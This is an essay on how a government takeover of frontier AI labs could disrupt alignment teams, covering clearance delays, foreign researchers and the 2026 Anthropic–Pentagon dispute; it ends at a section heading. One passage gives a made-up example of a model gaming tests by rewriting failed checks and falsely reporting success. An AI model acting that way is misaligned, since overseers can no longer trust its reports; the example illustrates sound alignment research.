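# Government takeover of frontier AI labs and the continuity of their alignment teams

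## What a government takeover could mean and what an alignment team needs

A government takeover of a frontier AI lab is any arrangement in which a state, rather than the lab, makes the main decisions about the lab's most advanced AI systems. A frontier AI lab, or frontier developer, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As of early December 2026, no state has taken over any of them. But the idea has moved from specialist writing into ordinary politics, partly because the newest models can find weaknesses in software and encryption that intelligence agencies want to know about first.

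These companies also employ alignment teams, which research how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and how to detect when they do not. The teams also advise the company on whether a model is safe to use or release. Their work depends on arrangements inside the company, such as who may access an unreleased model and whose objection can delay a launch. A new owner could change those arrangements, and so could a government that gives orders to the existing owner. It is hard to say how much of the work would survive, because no state has yet taken over a frontier lab. The evidence comes from smaller disputes between governments and labs, the history of other state laboratories, and models and forecasts.

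### Three forms of takeover

Most people take "nationalization" to mean that the state seizes ownership of a company. It takes the shares or assets, usually pays something for them, and appoints the managers. The offices, computers and models may stay where they were, but the staff have a new employer, and the company shares that make up much of their pay are replaced by whatever compensation the state offers. American law makes a sudden seizure difficult. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

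A government can own part of a company without running it. The US government, for example, holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel but has left its managers in charge. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something much closer to a takeover, a 50% public stake in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Supporters of public stakes want citizens to share in the profits, and some also want leverage over how companies use their most powerful systems. Opponents point out that the government would then profit from firms it is supposed to regulate. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, opposes both government ownership and central management, and treats the current proposals as a repeat of demands that came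 with earlier technologies.

The state could go further and merge the competing labs, or their best people and computers, into one government-led project. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and in 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast an AI version of it. Each lab has its own models, testing tools and rules about when a model is too dangerous to release. Unlike a simple change of owner, a merger would require somebody to choose among them, and some alignment researchers would have to work on a model they had never studied.

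Under binding direction, the company stays private, but the government dictates which models it trains, who may work on them, and when and to whom it releases them. The codebreaking dispute of late 2026 comes close to this. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking and eavesdropping service. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. The agency was also considering a rule that would let it see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

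Three rival companies stopped a line of cryptography research at the government's request, without a seizure or any known formal order. This example has limits, because a request is not binding and cryptography is a small part of what these companies do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption a special case, though he agreed that the government was right to claim the decision. Still, ownership is a poor guide to what an alignment team would experience. A government could decide which of a lab's researchers may see the next model without owning any of the lab, and a government that bought one might leave its researchers alone.

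### Soft nationalization and the steps towards seizure

State control can also grow gradually through rules, contracts and security requirements, without a change of owner. In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis, called this soft nationalization and sketched thirteen sets of policy levers. Some are familiar forms of regulation, such as oversight of a lab's operations or mandatory cybersecurity practices. Others would directly affect an alignment team. The government might classify research, restrict what key staff may disclose or whom they may work for next, or, at the extreme, require them to work for the state. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to combine such levers as their worries grew, and to fully nationalize labs only as a last resort.

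Their reasons were largely practical. Some frontier labs sit inside companies that are worth more than a trillion dollars and have built their long-term plans around AI, so removing the lab would damage the rest of the business and provoke a legal and political fight. American policymakers also tend to trust private competition to produce new technology. A government worried about cyberattacks or weapons can get the control it wants over those uses without also taking on a consumer chatbot business.

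Critics answered that these obstacles look large only while officials regard AI as an ordinary technology. A government that came to believe a lab was about to build something far more capable than any human would find the money and legal authority for full nationalization, or for something very hard to distinguish from it. The disagreement is mostly about how alarmed officials will become, and how fast. Cheng and Katzke thought officials would take years to become as alarmed as AI researchers, leaving time to try the intermediate measures. The events of 2026 fit this forecast reasonably well so far.

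*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, describes the process in stages. The first is visibility, in which companies report on their models, large computing clusters and safety incidents, and government evaluators test the models. The second is conditional permission, in which officials gain access to training runs, a say over the riskiest cyber and biological capabilities, and the power to hold back certain releases. The third is operational integration, in which labs run classified development streams, depend on defence contracts, use secure facilities and let the government direct some of their computing capacity. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these stages fail to satisfy the government, or if a crisis intervenes.

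The essay names four events that could move the US government along this path. A model might cross a widely recognized danger threshold, or officials might learn of a major training run too late. The armed forces might come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access, or a rival, most obviously China, might make a breakthrough. This is one analyst's judgement about politics, and the stages could overlap or arrive out of order. For example, the cryptography pause already looks like conditional permission applied to a single subject, even though the reporting rules of the visibility stage are still largely voluntary.

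The important changes for an alignment team could come well before the government owns the lab. Once a lab starts developing classified models, only some of its researchers can work on them.

As of December 2026, the United States is some way into the early stages and has seized no lab. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an order on AI (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). It sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before their planned release to trusted partners (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order does not create compulsory licensing. On 5 June Trump said the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies. In July *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026)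 covered a report that OpenAI had discussed handing over 5%. Tech Times reported that Anthropic was not in talks about a stake in June. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). That period ends around 12 February 2027. The task force's members discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, and Clayton may yet let the industry set up its own standards body (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). Such a body would leave more of the decisions with the companies.

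China has taken a different route, which the Cairo Review essay calls state steering. Beijing can already shape what private labs do through model registration, data rules, security reviews, party channels, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power, so it has less reason to seize them. Seizure could also backfire, because China's best labs need elite engineers, open research networks and room to experiment, and a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. The essay predicts that Beijing will tighten licensing, place party officials deeper inside companies and issue direct instructions before it considers formal seizure. It might go further if, for example, an indispensable lab resisted guidance or a military crisis broke out over Taiwan. The essay describes the main Chinese risk as slow over-steering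 and the main American one as a rushed, improvised intervention after a crisis. An alignment team would have some time to adapt to gradual pressure but very little to adapt to an emergency order.

### What an alignment team does in a week

An alignment team spends much of its time testing models. While a company trains a model, it saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and researchers test these in situations where a badly aligned system might lie, cheat, or get around a restriction. Others on the team work on training methods or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer. Some build monitors, often AI systems themselves, that watch the company's AI agents as they work and flag suspicious actions for a person to check. The team also writes reports before a release and meets to discuss what they should conclude.

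A made-up but realistic case shows how these jobs fit together. Suppose a new checkpoint is asked to fix faulty software but sometimes rewrites the failed test instead, then reports success. Researchers read transcripts to find out how often this happens and whether the model hides it. An interpretability specialist looks for internal signs that the model distinguishes cheating from an honest repair. Somebody else checks the training records and suspects that the automatic grader rewarded any solution that passed, even if the model had cheated. The team changes the grader, retrains a smaller copy of the model and tests it again. The cheating disappears from the transcripts. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the test doesn't catch, so the team designs a new test and asks an outside group to look for cheating too. The planned release is two weeks away,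 and somebody has to tell the people in charge that the problem may not be solved.

### The five parts of continuity

To do its job, the team in this case needed people, access to the newest models, compute, a say in decisions and contact with outside researchers. Continuity is the extent to which an alignment team keeps all five through a change of control.

The people matter because much of what they know is about particular models and failures. The researcher who suspected the grader may have seen the same fault a year earlier. An equally talented replacement would need time to learn where to look, and might first try a fix that had already failed.

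Alignment researchers need more than chat access to the newest models. They also need the checkpoints, the training records and access to the models' internal workings. A more capable model can behave in ways its predecessor never did, so a team limited to last year's model could do careful research and still miss important problems in the newest one.

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, run and study AI models. Retraining even a small copy of a model takes a lot of it, and alignment researchers compete for it with the people who build products and train the next model. Alignment teams can run short even without government involvement. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a new team for aligning very powerful systems. Jan Leike, who co-led that team, resigned in May 2024 and said it had sometimes struggled for compute. A government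 could worsen such shortages by reserving compute for military work, or relieve them by supplying machines that a private company could not afford.

A say in decisions is harder to measure. It can be a formal power to block a release, or only a chief executive's habit of listening to the team. Under a takeover, the person who needs to hear the team's warning might be an official who has never met them. The US government's 2026 restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model exposed uncertainty about who has the authority to delay or modify a release, a question to which the Cairo Review essay found no clear answer. An alignment team that had learned how to persuade its own company would have to learn how to persuade a government agency, and might not know which one to approach.

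Finally, outside researchers and auditors can repeat tests, question conclusions that insiders are comfortable with, and catch what insiders no longer notice. They are also a source of ideas and future recruits. But the team must be able to describe its work to them, and secrecy rules tend to restrict that first.

Losing one of the five can make the others less useful. Without access to the current model, a fully staffed team with plenty of compute can only study an outdated one. A team with excellent evidence but no say in decisions can only record its objections. Continuity also doesn't guarantee good work. A weak team might get through a takeover unchanged and still be weak, while a government that added compute and gave researchers real power to stop a release could improve alignment work.

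### Why a few months matter more than in 2023

Any change of control takes time, because lawyers have to settle contracts, managers have to reorganize teams, and researchers have to wait for permission to use systems they used the week before. In 2023 people still did most AI research themselves, and a few months' disruption delayed progress by roughly as long. AI systems now do part of that research, and the same Cairo Review essay cites Anthropic's June 2026 warning that models were coming closer to improving themselves without human help.

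If AI systems double the pace of research from its 2023 level, a six-month interruption covers as much progress as a year did at the earlier pace. If they quadruple it, the same six months covers two years of progress. These multiples are illustrations, and the real speedup would be uneven, since some experiments would still have to wait for a training run to finish or for computers to become free.

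One of Reuters' anonymous sources said the recent pause in cryptography research had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, Geo News reported. Two months is about two thirds of such a lead. The pause covered one subject and Anthropic's other work went on, so the company did not lose that much of its lead. But a takeover that stopped most of a lab's research for the same period could use up time that the project might otherwise have spent on safety.

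The effect on alignment work would depend heavily on who had to stop working. If the whole lab halted, its alignment team would not fall behind the lab's own models, although foreign rivals might catch up. If training continued while the alignment team waited, the researchers would return to a more capable system they had never tested. Security vetting could easily cause this if staff with clearances kept training the next model while alignment researchers waited for theirs. AI assistants might help the researchers catch up, as long as the team still had the models and the compute to run them.

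## Which researchers could stay: citizenship and security vetting

Researchers would need security clearances if the government classified a model or its training method, but not merely because it took over the lab. After classification, they would need a clearance even to look at their own past work. Officials grant clearances only to US citizens, and only after a background investigation. An alignment team could therefore lose its foreign members outright while its American members waited for clearances.

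### From application to access

Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, bar a contractor and its employees from seeing classified information until an agency has approved the company. A lab with classified defence contracts will already have this approval.

Each researcher then applies for a security clearance. Executive Order 12968 bars employees from access to classified information until officials have found them eligible. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire on matters such as past addresses, foreign contacts and drug use. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check the answers, and an adjudicator decides whether anything they found makes the person too great a risk.

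Security vetting takes most of a year for employees of private contractors, the closest match to lab staff. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported 2026 figures from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency showing that a first Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days: 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance, one level lower, took 197 days. At both levels the decision took longer than the investigation, so adding investigators would address less than half of the delay.

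Other official figures show shorter waits, partly because they leave out the slowest cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, from the senior officials who oversee vetting across the government, covers high-risk positions, including those that need Top Secret clearance. Among the fastest 90% of cases, the whole process took 205 days in the last quarter of 2025 and a projected 146 in the spring of 2026, against a target of 75. Older figures are unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found errors in 86% of the timeliness data it examined and concluded that much of what agencies reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

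Vetting may soon get faster. In June 2026 the clearance agency said AI was cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official described an attempt to have AI make many very small decisions and pass the result to a person. Average times that spring were still measured in months, so the typical applicant had not yet benefited.

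Many people can start work before their full investigation is finished, if officials make a favorable preliminary determination from the forms, the fingerprints and the most informative records. For high-risk positions, this determination took about 24 days in the spring of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* put the share of workers who can start this way at roughly 80%, though only about half of the agencies had supplied data. But being allowed to start work doesn't give someone access to everything. A government that regarded model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, as one of its most dangerous secrets might withhold them from anyone whose investigation was unfinished.

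Vetting continues after someone receives a clearance. The government used to reinvestigate people every few years, but now runs automated record checks on them continuously. Someone has to resolve each alert these checks raise, and the number of pending investigations into alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Contractors complained that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new programme, even while that person keeps working in a trusted job, and that the government sets no deadline for resolving it. In a merger of several labs, nearly everyone would be moving to a new programme and could be held up by an open alert.

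If the government denies a researcher clearance, the researcher has little recourse. A legal text on Open Casebook describes clearance decisions as often opaque, discretionary and hard to challenge, and drug use as a key factor in them. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left such decisions largely to the president and the agencies. The lab could move a rejected researcher to unclassified work, if the project still had any.

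### Foreign-born researchers and non-citizens

The most often quoted estimate of the foreign-born share of lab researchers comes from one person, a senior researcher at a leading American lab. Harris and Harris (2025) quote this researcher in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study from the consultancy Gladstone AI, as saying that "well over 50%" of the lab's researchers were foreign-born and that a "pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals. The study includes no count to support either statement.

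Broader data make the estimate plausible. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article on how labs could screen foreign staff, cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes US-born researchers with foreign degrees. Geraldine Richmond, a former under secretary at the Energy Department, said at the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025) that 60% of doctoral-level computer scientists and mathematicians working in the country were born abroad. Most of them do not work at frontier labs.

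Data on where researchers were born or educated do not show how many are noncitizens. Someone born in China or India who has become a US citizen can apply for a security clearance. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025) tracked 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them in companies. The study did not record citizenship or residency status, though some of the researchers have probably become citizens or permanent residents.

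A lab's non-citizen share must be lower than its foreign-born share, apart from the rare American-born person who has given up citizenship. Just Security points out that company-level figures are not public, so it is hard to say how much lower. The figures above cover whole labs or the whole field, and an alignment team could differ from both.

Export law generally treats permanent residents (green-card holders) like citizens, so they can use controlled technology without a special licence, but clearance law treats them as foreigners. A green-card holder could therefore have access to a model while it was only export-controlled and lose that access once it was classified.

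### Limited access and technology control plans

Non-citizens have one route into classified work, the Limited Access Authorization. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, it covers a single project, ends when the project does, and goes no higher than Secret. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* adds that officials grant it only rarely, to people with an unusual or urgently needed skill, and generally must show that nobody with a clearance is available. An interpretability researcher who knew a particular model well might meet that test, but a whole group of them probably would not. If the project were Top Secret, the authorization would not give any of them access.

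The rules are more flexible for a model that the government controls as an export but has not classified. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in San Francisco counts as exporting it to that person's country. Defence contractors and chipmakers have complied for decades by writing technology control plans, which set out who may use which technology and under what conditions. A proposal in Just Security would have AI labs do the same, with stricter checks for employees who have more access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watchlists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would face questions about their travel, business ties and contacts abroad. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo something close to a government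 investigation.

Alignment researchers would rarely qualify for the lightest check, because they test unreleased models and sometimes study them with the safeguards off. Chinese nationals would face the most difficulty. Many would need individual licences, and the lab would have to keep each applicant away from the controlled work until officials decided. Arms-export rules are stricter and set a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, so a lab would probably exclude them from tests meant to draw out weapons information, though they might still study whether the same model deceives its users.

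The US government has already shown that it can quickly cut foreign staff off from a lab's models. In June 2026 it required a licence before any foreign person, including those in the United States, could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from using them. During the restriction, which the Commerce Department lifted after 18 days, the researchers kept their jobs, but some could not use the models whose safety they worked on.

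Just Security also cites a report in The Information that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at all American labs. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order on AI. That same month, a presidential memorandum offered labs government help with vetting staff. This help could matter in California, where a lab that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee must disclose the inquiry and let the employee request a copy of the report. If the government did the vetting instead, it could withhold its intelligence and send the lab only a recommendation.

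### Researchers outside the United States

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where many of its researchers live and work under British law. An American takeover would not make them American employees, and most could not hold an American clearance. Even without authority over these researchers, the US government could order Google, an American company, to stop sending them the models.

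The June restriction would have had roughly this effect. It required a licence to send the two models to any destination, or to any foreign person wherever they were. An American researcher in a London office would therefore have lost access along with British colleagues, and a British researcher would not have regained it by flying to California.

The British government could vet the London staff itself. Arms-export rules set a precedent by allowing some transfers of technical data based on another government's clearance. But the two governments would have to agree on which models to share, who could work on them and where to store the weights. They might agree in a gradual takeover. In an emergency, the London team would more likely spend the first months on older or openly available models.

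### What government laboratories have done

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have faced this problem for decades, and people were arguing bitterly about it before frontier AI was involved. At a February 2025 Senate hearing, Senator Tom Cotton said that about 8,000 of the 40,000 foreign scientists in the laboratories in a recent year were Chinese or Russian. Paul Dabbar, who had overseen the laboratories in the first Trump administration, wanted to ban scientists from hostile countries by default and let officials grant waivers. Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer, also wanted tighter protection, but warned that shutting out foreign scientists would help China as much as ignoring its spying would.

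An act of Congress that took effect in April 2025 bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, unless they are also American citizens or permanent residents or the energy secretary grants a waiver (Ambrose, 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). Shortly before it took effect, Livermore's director told Congress that the laboratory had about 60 Chinese citizens without permanent residence (Zhang, 2025, *DOE National Labs Describe Impacts from Trump Orders*). Los Alamos had about 100 people from the four countries, and the number was falling.

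The weapons laboratories already denied classified information to all foreign nationals, so the ban affected people doing other work, such as basic physics. An alignment team's foreign members could therefore be at risk even in an unclassified annex, since officials who worry about a laboratory's secret work may come to worry about its open work too. In January 2026 Cotton and ten other senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese nationals from every national laboratory because they feared for the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

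Livermore's restrictions came from the 2025 law. Ars Technica's *Major government research lab appears to be squeezing out foreign scientists* (February 2026) describes a wider squeeze at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. According to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), a NIST laboratory director confirmed to staff that non-citizens could stay for only three years, including time already served. Scientists understood that the limit applied even to green-card holders, and some group leaders expected to lose eight or more people. A senior scientist said that managers had advised them to hire an American, have the foreign researcher train the new hire, and then let the foreign researcher go.

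NIST published no policy. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) demanded that it explain the changes and pause them until Congress could consider them. They asked for a briefing by 25 February but had heard nothing by the end of that day. On 24 February, senior managers had told scientists that the decisions were not final. People had already started looking for other jobs because of the unwritten rule.

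### A team of sixty in its first year

Suppose a government classifies a lab's work on 1 January, when the lab's alignment team has 60 members. Assume that 24 of them (40%) are not citizens, a guess deliberately set below estimates of the foreign-born share. The other 36 apply for Top Secret clearance immediately, and all receive it after eight months. The non-citizens get no access that year. Nobody resigns, and nobody can contribute to the classified work without access.

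The 36 citizens lose 8 months each and the 24 non-citizens lose 12, so each group loses 288 researcher-months. The total loss is 576 of a possible 720 researcher-months, or 80% of the team's year. The table shows the results with some of these assumptions changed.

| Assumptions | Lost by citizens | Lost by non-citizens | Total lost (share of 720) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% non-citizens, excluded all year; citizens wait 8 months | 288 | 288 | 576 (80%) |
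| Only 20% are non-citizens | 384 | 144 | 528 (73%) |
| 60% are non-citizens | 192 | 432 | 624 (87%) |
| Citizens start after 1 month on interim access | 36 | 288 | 324 (45%) |
| Non-citizens also get in, after 8 months | 288 | 192 | 480 (67%) |
| Everyone starts after 1 month | 36 | 24 | 60 (8%) |

The rule on interim access matters most for citizens, and it matters far more than the uncertain share of non-citizens. Letting citizens start after one month saves 252 researcher-months, compared with 48 from halving the non-citizen share. With an eight-month wait, almost everyone is shut out for most of the year, so it makes little difference who is a citizen.

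Once citizens can start early, non-citizens account for 288 of the 324 months lost, so the missing figures on nationality become important. By the second year all the citizens are at work, but the 24 non-citizens lose another 288 months, and they lose the same again every year until the rules change or the team replaces them.

The example understates the disruption from a takeover by assuming that the clearance agency could take in thousands of lab employees at once without slowing down, although its backlog was already growing in 2026. It also overstates the disruption in another way, because researchers without access could still study open models or develop methods for others to apply. The comparison between the rows is more reliable than the totals.

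### The case for strict vetting

A team that lost 80% of its year to vetting would have good reason to call it a safety problem, but lax vetting can also reduce the time available for safety work. Harris and Harris argue that an adversary who steals the weights of a model in development eliminates the owner's lead in training that model. If a project planned to use part of that lead for alignment work, a theft could eliminate that time before the work began.

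Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, most of whom they do not name, and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier labs. Outsiders cannot easily check this conclusion. One former OpenAI researcher described a flaw that, in his assessment, would have let any employee copy model weights off the company's servers undetected. Researchers also told them that some training methods could make a rival's work ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such a method to another in ten minutes. Securing the data centre cannot prevent that conversation, so the project also has to decide which researchers to trust.

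Citizenship is a poor measure of whether a researcher is vulnerable to foreign pressure. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that Beijing pressures people, including American citizens, through their relatives and property in China. A rule that admitted only US citizens would exclude a New Zealander with no connection to China, and it would not help officials assess an American whose parents live in Shanghai.

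Harris and Harris accept "a direct trade-off between security and technical bench depth", where bench depth means the number of capable people a project can call on. They expect strict measures to slow research and frustrate researchers, but they still want detailed questions about family and travel, continuous monitoring of communications, and inspections of personal phones and laptops.

One proposal for keeping more of the talent is a clearance process that is faster and more thorough than the ordinary one. It would search public records, foreign-language sources and commercially available data that investigators now often ignore. An executive order could let private firms do some of the vetting, make membership of the project depend on the results, and protect labs that dismissed people who failed. The proposal would also greatly expand the Limited Access Authorization for foreigners.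 That would help only if the government also extended the authorization above the Secret level or kept part of the alignment work at or below it.

When officials build the faster process matters as much as how they design it. If they built it before a takeover, most of the 60 researchers might miss a few weeks of work. But if they started only after classifying the research, the team would have to wait under the old process while they wrote the new one.

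## Which researchers would leave: resignation and refusal

A researcher who passes vetting, or never needs it, can still decide not to work for the government. Some would resign. Others would stay but refuse particular tasks, such as training a model to help choose military targets, and others might put in less effort. Alignment researchers can find new jobs as easily as most of their colleagues. But many of them entered the field because they worry about how AI systems will be used or what the systems will do on their own, and a takeover would change who makes decisions about both.

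In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the former lab engineer jhallard imagines a government forcing a lab to retrain a model so that it no longer refuses military requests. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, because the order undoes their own work and they are rich enough to abandon their shares. The details are invented, but the scenario grew out of a real dispute, and the reactions to that dispute are the best evidence so far of what lab staff do when a government makes demands about their models.

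### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms let the military use it to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

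Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He based these arguments on the company's understanding of how its models behave and where they fail, which is the kind of knowledge an alignment team produces. The dispute was therefore partly about whether a customer had to accept a developer's judgement of its own model.

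On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead treat the company as essential to national defence and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for that purpose, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

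Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On the morning of 4 March, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The formal designation letter reached Anthropic the same day.

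Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing the government's views on AI, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misused the law on supply chain risks.

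In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, although the administration was divided about Anthropic (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On 25 September the Washington appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

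The two judges in the majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security tasks the Pentagon considered part of the contract. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to a report carried by AM 590 The Answer. Even if the full court overturns the majority's reasoning, it could matter to alignment researchers, because they help decide what a model will refuse to do. Under a takeover, officials who shared the majority's fear could mistake that ordinary work for sabotage, and researchers who expected this would have another reason to leave.

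### Letters, a court brief and a few resignations

Anthropic's own staff had less reason to protest, since their company had refused. Most of the protest came from employees of Google and OpenAI, which were also negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of the two companies had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter that supported Anthropic's limits and asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses. Signatures soon passed 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, and about half the signers gave their names. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand.

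The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models. Dean then joined more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees in a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a direct competitor. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported that they signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would damage the whole American AI industry.

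OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. Kalinowski objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and to lethal autonomy without human authorization, and thought OpenAI had not deliberated enough about either. Kalinowski was senior but not on an alignment team. Sam Altman later apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

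In late April, Google signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", after close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. The number of signers later grew to around a thousand. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. A researcher who had spent months building such a safeguard might then have to help remove it.

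Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over the deal. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes months of attempts to get stronger restrictions before the resignation. In a statement published as turntrout, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner accuses the company of breaking its founding promise. In a longer account with the same title, Turner describes asking senior figures in AI ethics and safety to act, which nearly all of them declined to do. This is the clearest known case of a safety researcher leaving a lab over a government's demands, but it is also some evidence that most people in a similar position stay.

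Two more people left DeepMind in October. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, objected to the company's current military contracts rather than to any future catastrophe (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, said that Google's oversight was too weak both for military uses of AI and for the safe development of superintelligence, according to a Chinese account of a BBC report (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ["I am ashamed of my work"]). The BBC had also spoken to others who were leaving.

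Staff have other ways to object. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that DeepMind employees in Britain began trying to form a union in May over the military contracts. But this kind of pressure has weakened. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Google kept its military contract in 2026. A former employee who had quit over Maven told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' leverage, and that Google had since closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organize. Google could also point out that its competitors had agreed to similar terms.

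The 2026 protests produced two letters with around a thousand signatures each, and four resignations by people who were publicly named. The real number of resignations is probably higher, since many people leave without explaining why. Signing a letter is a poor guide to whether someone will quit, because signers give up much less than people who leave. These employees were reacting to a contract. A takeover would also change their employer or their managers, and possibly their pay and their right to publish, so more of them might leave.

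### Departures that no government caused

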